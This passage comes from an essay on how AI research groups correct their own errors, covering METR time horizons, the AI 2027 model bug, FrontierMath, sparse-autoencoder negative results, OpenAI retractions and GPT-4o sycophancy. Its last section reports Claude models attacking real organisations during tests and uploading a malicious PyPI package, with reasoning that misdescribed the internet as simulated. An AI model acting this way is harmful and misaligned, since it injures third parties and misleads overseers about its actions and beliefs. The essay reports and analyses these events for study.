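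He also tried eleven other ways of fitting a curve. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. To compare their accuracy, he left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the results he had left out. The best predictions came from giving every AI model the same slope. METR's published method estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

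About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% time horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning problems from a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these problems, on which the previous version had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. He suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

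The task lengths are also uncertain. When METR has no successful human attempt to time, a researcher estimates the length, and Barry calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the truth. Because of this noise, the longest listed lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the scores of models that pass those tasks. To estimate the effect, he added more noise to the lengths, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warns readers not to rely heavily on the result, since the same amount of extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon.

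The penalty was a mistake. The other items in the table are choices on which competent analysts could differ, but several of them matter more than the mistake did, and most of them lower the 50% time horizons of recent models. METR kept 11 hours 59 minutes as its estimate, which is defensible because most of the alternatives stay inside the published interval and Barry did not think any of them conclusive. Still, readers of the chart cannot tell that most of the remaining doubts suggest a lower estimate. METR did add a warning on May 8 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

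### The AI 2027 timelines model

The "false graph" was only one of titotal's complaints about *AI 2027*. Most of the critique dealt with the model behind the scenario's dates. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, and assumes that AI speeds up research along the way by taking over more of it.

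The AI 2027 forecasters expected to have made mistakes and advertised an *error bounty*, a payment to outsiders who find faults in published work. They paid $500 each to titotal, a computational physicist, and Peter Johnson, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

The most important bug made AI accelerate research much too early in the published model. The model uses a multiplier for how much faster AI research goes with help from AI than without it. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two values, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives a multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

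The fault showed up when titotal ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. At a point as far before the start as the halfway point is after it, the published formula gives 1.1 × √(1.1/8.5), or about 0.4, which would mean that researchers with early AI tools worked at 40% of the speed of researchers with none. The forecasters concede that they would have caught the bug if they had run this check before publishing. They also say that the repaired model fits past time horizons well partly by luck.

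Fixing this bug alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. All the changes together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the 27-month shift came from fixing other problems that titotal and Johnson raised, plus a few small improvements the forecasters made themselves.

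These figures describe one version of the model with Lifland's settings. A second version had originally given December 2028, and Lifland's own median, after allowing for things the models left out, was already 2030. The corrections therefore brought the model closer to what he believed. A reader who took August 2027 as his forecast was wrong about both his opinion and the date his model would have given without the errors.

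titotal did not think that repairs could save the model. In physics, titotal wrote, people want a model to have a strong conceptual justification or to match existing data before they make decisions with it, and this one failed on both counts. A central example was the assumption, to which the forecasters gave 45% weight, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Like the curve that the forecasters had meant to draw on their graph, this one reaches infinity after a fixed time, which is 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5. The starting point doesn't enter into it. Today's AI could have a time horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, and the curve would reach infinity on the same day.

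The forecasters reply that nobody should change the starting point alone. They think doubling speed depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a tiny time horizon would also take longer over its first doublings. This answers the objection about a starting horizon of nanoseconds, but only for someone who already accepts that doublings get faster as AI improves, which is the disputed assumption. The forecasters agree that the recent speedup in METR's data is weak evidence for this assumption. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If they are right, growth has to accelerate at some point, but it doesn't follow that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right figure.

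Lifland tested the 10% against his own intuitions by estimating how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what his estimates would imply. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier as tasks go from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. By his own account, the curve rises too fast at short time horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but found no comparably simple one that fitted better.

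The forecasters responded to the charge that the model was bad by saying that it had important limitations and a few outright errors, and that "this sort of thing is normal". They said that correcting some badly wrong parameters in Davidson's earlier, influential model of AI progress had moved its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Such examples show that large revisions are common in this field, but they don't justify trusting a particular date. The exact median deserves little weight if two outsiders can move it by more than two years.

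The forecasters are more persuasive when they compare a flawed model with having none. Someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about the future of AI, even if only by ignoring it, and other people can check a published model but not a hunch. titotal advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but pointed out that people still have to decide which possibilities to plan for.

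The forecasters were slower to tell readers about the changes. Lifland put an updated model on the website in June 2025 without announcing it, and later apologised. The full reply to titotal came months afterwards. By then the forecasters had added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and a note dated November 22 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Their reply also mentions that titotal had wrongly claimed their write-up left out one of the model's parameters. Titotal withdrew the claim when they pointed out the error.

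The forecasters offered bets because a bounty can settle whether code does what its author intended, but not whether the forecast is right. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes a bet with Jan Kulveit. He will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 as an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and will receive $100 if it doesn't. The terms list who may judge the bet.

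### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The original version had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, and it can fail an ambiguous problem despite correctly answering one reasonable reading of it.

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, which was too low. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), it said that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and used 10% as a conservative figure.

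The first corrections of 2026 were small. On January 23, Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers and listed the five models, or settings of a model, that had answered correctly. The other had a faulty problem statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. Epoch AI also fixed a public sample problem whose wording didn't match what its author had intended. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

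On May 11 Epoch AI put a warning on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after human review. A month later it released version 2, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, which is six times the original estimate of the error rate and more than four times the conservative one.

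The October article shows how such an error affects other estimates. Epoch AI had found that models had together solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and guessed that repeated attempts by the same models would raise this to at most 70%. It assumed another 10% were faulty and concluded that about 20% were probably beyond current models. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. With 43% in place of 10%, the solvable and faulty shares add up to 113%, so the subtraction no longer shows that any problems were beyond current models, though some may have been.

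Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version of FrontierMath in June, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The similar ranking suggests that the faults had lowered most models' scores to a similar degree. The faults therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but the old scores understated how much mathematics AI could do.

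Comparisons over time now need care too. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) compares Fable 5's 88% with the score of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, which was below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. That earlier score predates Version 2, so part of the rise may come from the corrected problems. The corrections can't account for most of it, because Epoch AI changed or removed only 19 of the 50 problems in that tier.

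If the AI in an AI-assisted review mainly flags problems where its answer differs from the answer key, it will miss those where both are wrong in the same way, and the remaining errors will tend to favour the models. Epoch AI had people check the flagged problems, but that check wouldn't catch errors in problems the AI never flagged.

Outsiders had little chance to find the faults themselves, because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 problems private so that AI companies can't train on them. The only outside organisation able to check most of the answers was OpenAI, whose models the benchmark tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to the statements and solutions of all but 50 of them.

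### The corrections as ledgers

Epoch AI's record is the easiest to use. Readers can tell from the version number which problems a score refers to. The old version stays online with its own changelog, and the new page gives both the number of faulty problems and the total, so anyone who finds an old score can see what replaced it. METR's update log has a date but no old figure, so a reader who remembers 14.5 hours has to find Barry's note or Cotra's footnote to learn what happened. Adding a line to the log with the old and new estimates for each model would fix this.

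The AI Futures Project gives the fullest account of the arguments. In its reply, the project goes through titotal's objections one at a time, including those it rejects, so readers can judge how much of the critique succeeded. But someone who saw only the original date of August 2027 would have to read through a very long post to find the revised date of November 2029.

All three projects set out a method or a set of problems before they had the results they later corrected, which limits how far they could adjust their claims afterwards. This limit is weakest for the timelines model, because many of its settings are judgements. Lifland could fix a bug and change his mind about a setting in the same update. The 27-month shift combines both kinds of change, so the separate figure of nine months for the bug is useful. METR's correction is easier to interpret because it changed only the penalty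 and left Barry's alternatives out of the published estimates.

The projects differ most in how much outsiders can check. The AI Futures Project published its code and paid for criticism, and two people outside the project found faults that changed its forecast dates. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so anyone can refit the curves, but most of its tasks are private. METR didn't say in its log or in Barry's note who found the penalty mistake, so readers can't tell whether publishing the code and data helped. Keeping the FrontierMath problems secret protects the test from contamination, but it also left Epoch AI to find most of the errors itself, more than a year after it had finalized the problem set. Epoch AI could bring in outside checkers by offering a bounty to mathematicians who agree to keep the problems confidential.

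## Research teams that reported the failure of their own methods

METR, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI corrected their numbers and kept their methods. When a research team concludes that a method itself doesn't work, it can drop the method without giving a reason, report the failure with the evidence that changed its mind, or go further and retract an earlier claim. Readers need to know which it did, because a team can abandon a method whose published results were all correct.

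The best-documented case in AI safety comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. For several years, most researchers in the field believed that a model's individual neurons are mostly unreadable, and many believed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the solution. Both beliefs lost support in 2025 and 2026, partly because of researchers who had helped establish them.

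### Unreadable neurons and their remedy

A neuron is a small unit in a network that produces a single number, its activation. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

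The usual explanation was superposition. On this view a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. If x is the list of n activations at some point in the network, then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Each f is the direction for one concept, m is much larger than n, and almost all of the a's are zero at any moment. An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, and its decoder adds up one learned direction for each nonzero entry of z to produce a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

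‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zⱼ|

The first part keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second keeps most of z at zero. Researchers call the entries of z latents, and hoped that each would match one concept. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers relied on indirect measures, such as how closely x̂ matches x and how easily a person or another AI model can describe what activates a latent.

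### Casper's ten predictions

In May 2024 Anthropic published a paper that applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. About two weeks earlier Stephen Casper, a researcher outside the company, had posted ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, each with a probability. Three were demonstrations on hand-picked examples, which he put at 80% to 99%. He gave 5% to 25% to each of the other seven, which were harder and included fixing a harmful behaviour, spotting anomalies, and editing behaviours not chosen for being easy. Several of the seven required SAEs to compete with established methods.

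In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) judged that Anthropic had done the first three things and none of the other seven. His scoring rule gives 1 − p points for each thing done and −p for each thing not done, where p is the probability he gave it. The first three earned 0.26 points and the other seven lost 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

The negative score is weaker evidence than it appears. It equals the number of items done minus the number expected. Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74 and Anthropic did three, so the shortfall was less than one item. If the items were independent, his probabilities gave about a one-in-three chance that none of the seven would happen. The score also depends on how much work a company puts into a single paper. The predictions were very accurate as forecasts, with a Brier score of about 0.02.

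The list was more useful than the total because Casper had said before publication what would count as evidence of practical value, and Anthropic's paper had not supplied it. He also asked whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. Some readers thought this unfair. One said that testing SAEs on a large model was valuable in itself, and that independent researchers couldn't have done it. Casper had also complained that hype about interpretability had misled policymakers. Other readers blamed the investment firm a16z, which had told governments that the problem was solved, while Anthropic's researchers had said it was far from solved. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought that Anthropic's broad claims had contributed to the misunderstanding.

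Traders in a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, later bet on whether anyone in the field would achieve at least eight of the ten items on his list within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. This was a high bar because it required at least five of the seven items that Casper had thought unlikely. The creator settled the market as "no" in June 2025.

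### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also invested heavily in SAEs and released a large public collection of them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting prompts from users who want help doing harm.

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The team compared it with probes that used one or a few SAE latents. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt and the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe limited to a few real concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every activation.

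The training data had 4,046 examples. Some of the harmful requests were inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some examples paired harmful-looking text with a harmless task, such as counting the words. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes using a single latent generally did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

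The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE was therefore losing information about harmful intent, which mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help with one part of the project. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was detecting question marks, which worked only because the harmful dataset contained no questions. The team removed this and similar spurious differences between the datasets before comparing the probes. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probes benefited too.

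The team announced that they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They based this on their own experiment, on other groups' reports of failure on related tasks, and on the fact that the few clear successes mostly involved niche or contrived problems. They also said that SAEs were not useless and that they might return to them. Their detailed report of failure included the prediction, the experiment and the decision. But the team was giving up a hope about what SAEs would become, which didn't require anyone to withdraw a published result.

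Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the test had shown. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because the test depends on a separate assumption that a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few concepts. A DeepMind researcher replied that a useful tool ought to find harmful intent, and that the gap counted against SAEs whatever its cause. Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, but it does show that they were not the better tool for this job.

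The forum's moderators promoted the post, praising it for reporting negative results and for a well-calibrated change of mind. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had made a wider change over the past year, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly.

### Better baselines and partly random SAEs

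*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported another negative result, from tests of SAE probes on 113 classification tasks. The paper shares two authors with the DeepMind post, so the studies are not fully independent. For each task, the researchers chose the best standard method on one set of data and measured its performance on another. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates, and the difference in performance showed what the SAEs had added. They tested conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change of subject matter, but SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

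The two lead authors, who sign their forum post as Subhash and Josh, had published a more favourable early version a few months before. They now describe their results as "substantially more negative" and explain how the early successes disappeared. For example, when every method used only the last word or word fragment of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text and the standard methods still used only the end, but fell to 8.7% once one of the standard methods could use the whole text too. On very noisy data, SAEs had seemed to win because the researchers had picked the best method using the final test scores.

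A disclosure like this helps other researchers more than the negative result alone. Anyone who sees a similar gain from SAEs now knows to check whether the competing method had the same information. Subhash and Josh admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes it more credible that they looked hard for an advantage.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the indirect measures that researchers had used to judge SAEs. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Some directions occurred much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction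 was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a similar design, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200.

The team then trained SAEs on real language models while holding one part at or near its random starting values. If the usual measures detect real concepts, these SAEs should score much worse than ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to a model.

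The "random" SAEs could still learn more than that label suggests. The first two versions froze either the encoder or the decoder and trained the other. In the third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction at that limit can still have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to its starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of over 2,000 dimensions. The experiment therefore discredits the measures more than it discredits SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues draw their main conclusion about the measures. Korznikov had helped introduce an SAE design in 2025, but the main experiments leave it out, so this is only partly a case of self-falsification.

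### What SAEs may still be good for

The question-mark latent is the kind of discovery that defenders of SAEs have in mind. An SAE learns its latents without labels, so it may reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. Kantamneni and colleagues also used simpler methods to find similar faults in datasets, but Subhash and Josh say that finding them was considerably easier with SAEs and the public tools for browsing them. They also suspect that their simpler method would miss any giveaway other than the most prominent one.

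Marks puts more weight on cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. He had worked on one such case, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Researchers can find the latents related to gender and switch them off, even without labelled data about gender. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also does well on this task. Marks says this makes him less confident that the technique will work on harder problems, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound. He also accepts that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds substantially.

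SAEs could still plausibly serve the more modest purpose of generating hypotheses, but the question about baselines applies here too, since a simpler tool might suggest the same hypotheses.

### The return to neurons

Doubts about SAEs gave researchers a reason to recheck whether neurons were as hard to interpret as people had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Each neuron's activation multiplies a fixed output vector, and the model adds these vectors together. Earlier researchers had used the entries of the sum, each of which mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Using the activations themselves, Arora's team found circuits (the sets of units responsible for a behaviour) that were about 100 times smaller.

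Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs by using a better method for estimating each neuron's influence. About 200 neurons almost completely accounted for how a model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The team checked this by setting everything outside this circuit to its average value, then doing the same to the circuit itself. Simple grammar is an easy case, but they also traced a task in which the model works out a state's capital from one of its cities. They present the old view as a general belief in the field, so they were correcting other people's comparison rather than retracting a claim of their own.

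In October 2026, Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that evidence he had helped to publish was wrong. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The 2020 paper *Zoom In* introduced this as superposition. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also says it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

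This retraction is unusually complete. Cammarata identifies the paper, the example and the mistaken inference, and explains how the mistake affected later work. But only Cammarata signed it, so readers can't tell from it whether Olah agrees. Readers of *Zoom In* also need a link from that paper to the essay.

A clear retraction doesn't prove the claim that replaces it. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that would benefit if neurons were easy to read. The company's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concedes that some neurons are polysemantic. It also reports that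 switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model raised that model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

An outside group, inneratom-ai, soon tested that result on 23 models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), it found that Goodfire had left one always-active part of its model untouched. With that part included, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is a lot to interpret even if every neuron has one job. The group has not yet tested the 90% figure but says it plans to.

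Anthropic was right in 2023 that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but it may have been wrong to conclude that people can't understand neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

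Shone and Dunlap list the old objections as findings of earlier research and cite the 2023 paper among their sources. They didn't write that paper, so they were revising their colleagues' view, not retracting their own. Three months earlier, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and Batson had co-written the 2023 paper. Anthropic has published both views, so readers need to check who wrote each paper to see who held which view.

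The companion post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that readable neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found that SAEs also fell short of this kind of classifier. The neurons did steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and needed no training.

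In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term plan of breaking models down into interpretable components. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate real misbehaviour by AI systems and concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Those would be good reasons to change course even if the old plan had been succeeding, so they don't show whether it had failed.

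### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, revised its account of a project within a few months. It had tried to build a filter reliable enough to stop a story-writing model from ever describing someone getting hurt. Contractors looked for passages that fooled the filter, and Redwood retrained it on what they found, a technique called adversarial training. In its first report, in May 2022, Redwood emphasised that contractors using a software tool needed 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13.

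In a follow-up that September, Redwood wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal. The filter still failed on randomly sampled text, adversarial training hadn't lowered that failure rate, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. Redwood also added a note to the first post to say that its tone had been too positive for such weak results.

The measurements in the first report still stood, but Redwood corrected the impression the report had given, which most corrections policies don't cover. It put the correction where readers of the original would see it. It also declined to call the project a proper negative result, because its own training choices might have caused the failure. Anyone who cites the project as proof that adversarial training doesn't work claims more than Redwood did.

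### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, spent most of its history on mathematical and technical research into alignment. In 2018 it announced new research directions and said it would keep most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it said this programme had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time.

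As of 2026, MIRI's critics and defenders disagree about whether it ever clearly retracted its earlier plans. The 2020 statement counts in MIRI's favour, since few organisations admit as directly that their main programme has failed. But most of the work was private, so outsiders can't check which ideas failed or why, and MIRI has few published results to withdraw.

MIRI's 2024 explanation doesn't make clear whether it believes its older plans were reasonable but time ran out, or were mistakes from the start. Either belief would justify the new strategy, but only the second would call for a retraction. MIRI could settle much of the dispute by listing its main earlier plans with their dates and saying which it believes about each.

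## What the largest AI companies disclose about their own errors

Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders covered one method and came from one research team. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish research, safety reports and policies, but none appears to keep a single public list of the statements it got wrong.

Two smaller lists come close to a public record of errors. OpenAI's history file records changes to its 722 mathematics manuscripts. Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives safety targets the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry, on red-teaming (attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses), gives the goal as it stood in February 2026, the deadline of January 1, 2027, and the completion date of October 6, 2026. Anyone looking for other errors has to search blog posts, policy changelogs and press statements.

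### Mathematical results

Proofs are among the easiest claims to withdraw. A reader can point to the faulty line, and anyone with the right training can confirm the error without access to the company's models or data. OpenAI could also trace its sign error from the first manuscript to the two that depended on it. Nobody had to decide whether the company had behaved badly, and 719 other manuscripts remained.

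OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each of the three mathematics manuscripts it withdrew and revised 14 others, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界. Some revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements, clarified assumptions or updated a citation. A spokesperson said that OpenAI withdraws papers it can't repair. The 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, and a count of withdrawals alone would miss 14 of them.

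Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call such repairs normal for research at this level. They report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step and catch any sign error. But when they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. OpenAI warned in its own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

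Leech and colleagues also give the number of attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them. It described 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems that cost under $2,000 each. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

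Companies have had more trouble with claims that a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder reported that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil's post later disappeared, and other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Deleting a post keeps it from spreading the claim further, but also removes the place where later readers would look for the correction.

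OpenAI did better in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. It posted its model's attempts at all ten problems. Six days later, it announced that it no longer believed the proof for problem 2 was correct, though it had originally thought the proof was probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) credits the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis for the change. It also discloses that people chose the best of several attempts for some problems, which matters for judging what the model can do alone.

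In August 2026, some mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematical work. OpenAI responded that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make "small updates" to the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The mathematicians wanted the company to follow the same academic standards they do, which require more than correct results.

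### OpenAI on sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had fallen short. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin", but he praised the longer one that followed on May 2 and compared it to a good engineering post-mortem.

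The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), identifies a bad decision as well as a technical fault. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy.

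OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward signal in training. It believes this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This is plausible, since people often approve of answers that agree with them. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't test it.

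The account ends with OpenAI promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also promises to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done in April. These promises have no deadlines, but outsiders can still compare them with what the company did next, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to do that July.

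### Anthropic on its security tests

Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation it had given in public. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

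In September, Anthropic took back its July explanation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning. That reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated, but Anthropic now concluded that the reasoning was biased, because the models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the models' own statements.

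The strongest evidence for the new explanation comes from experiments on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at various points in the transcript and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the raw results of its actions without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

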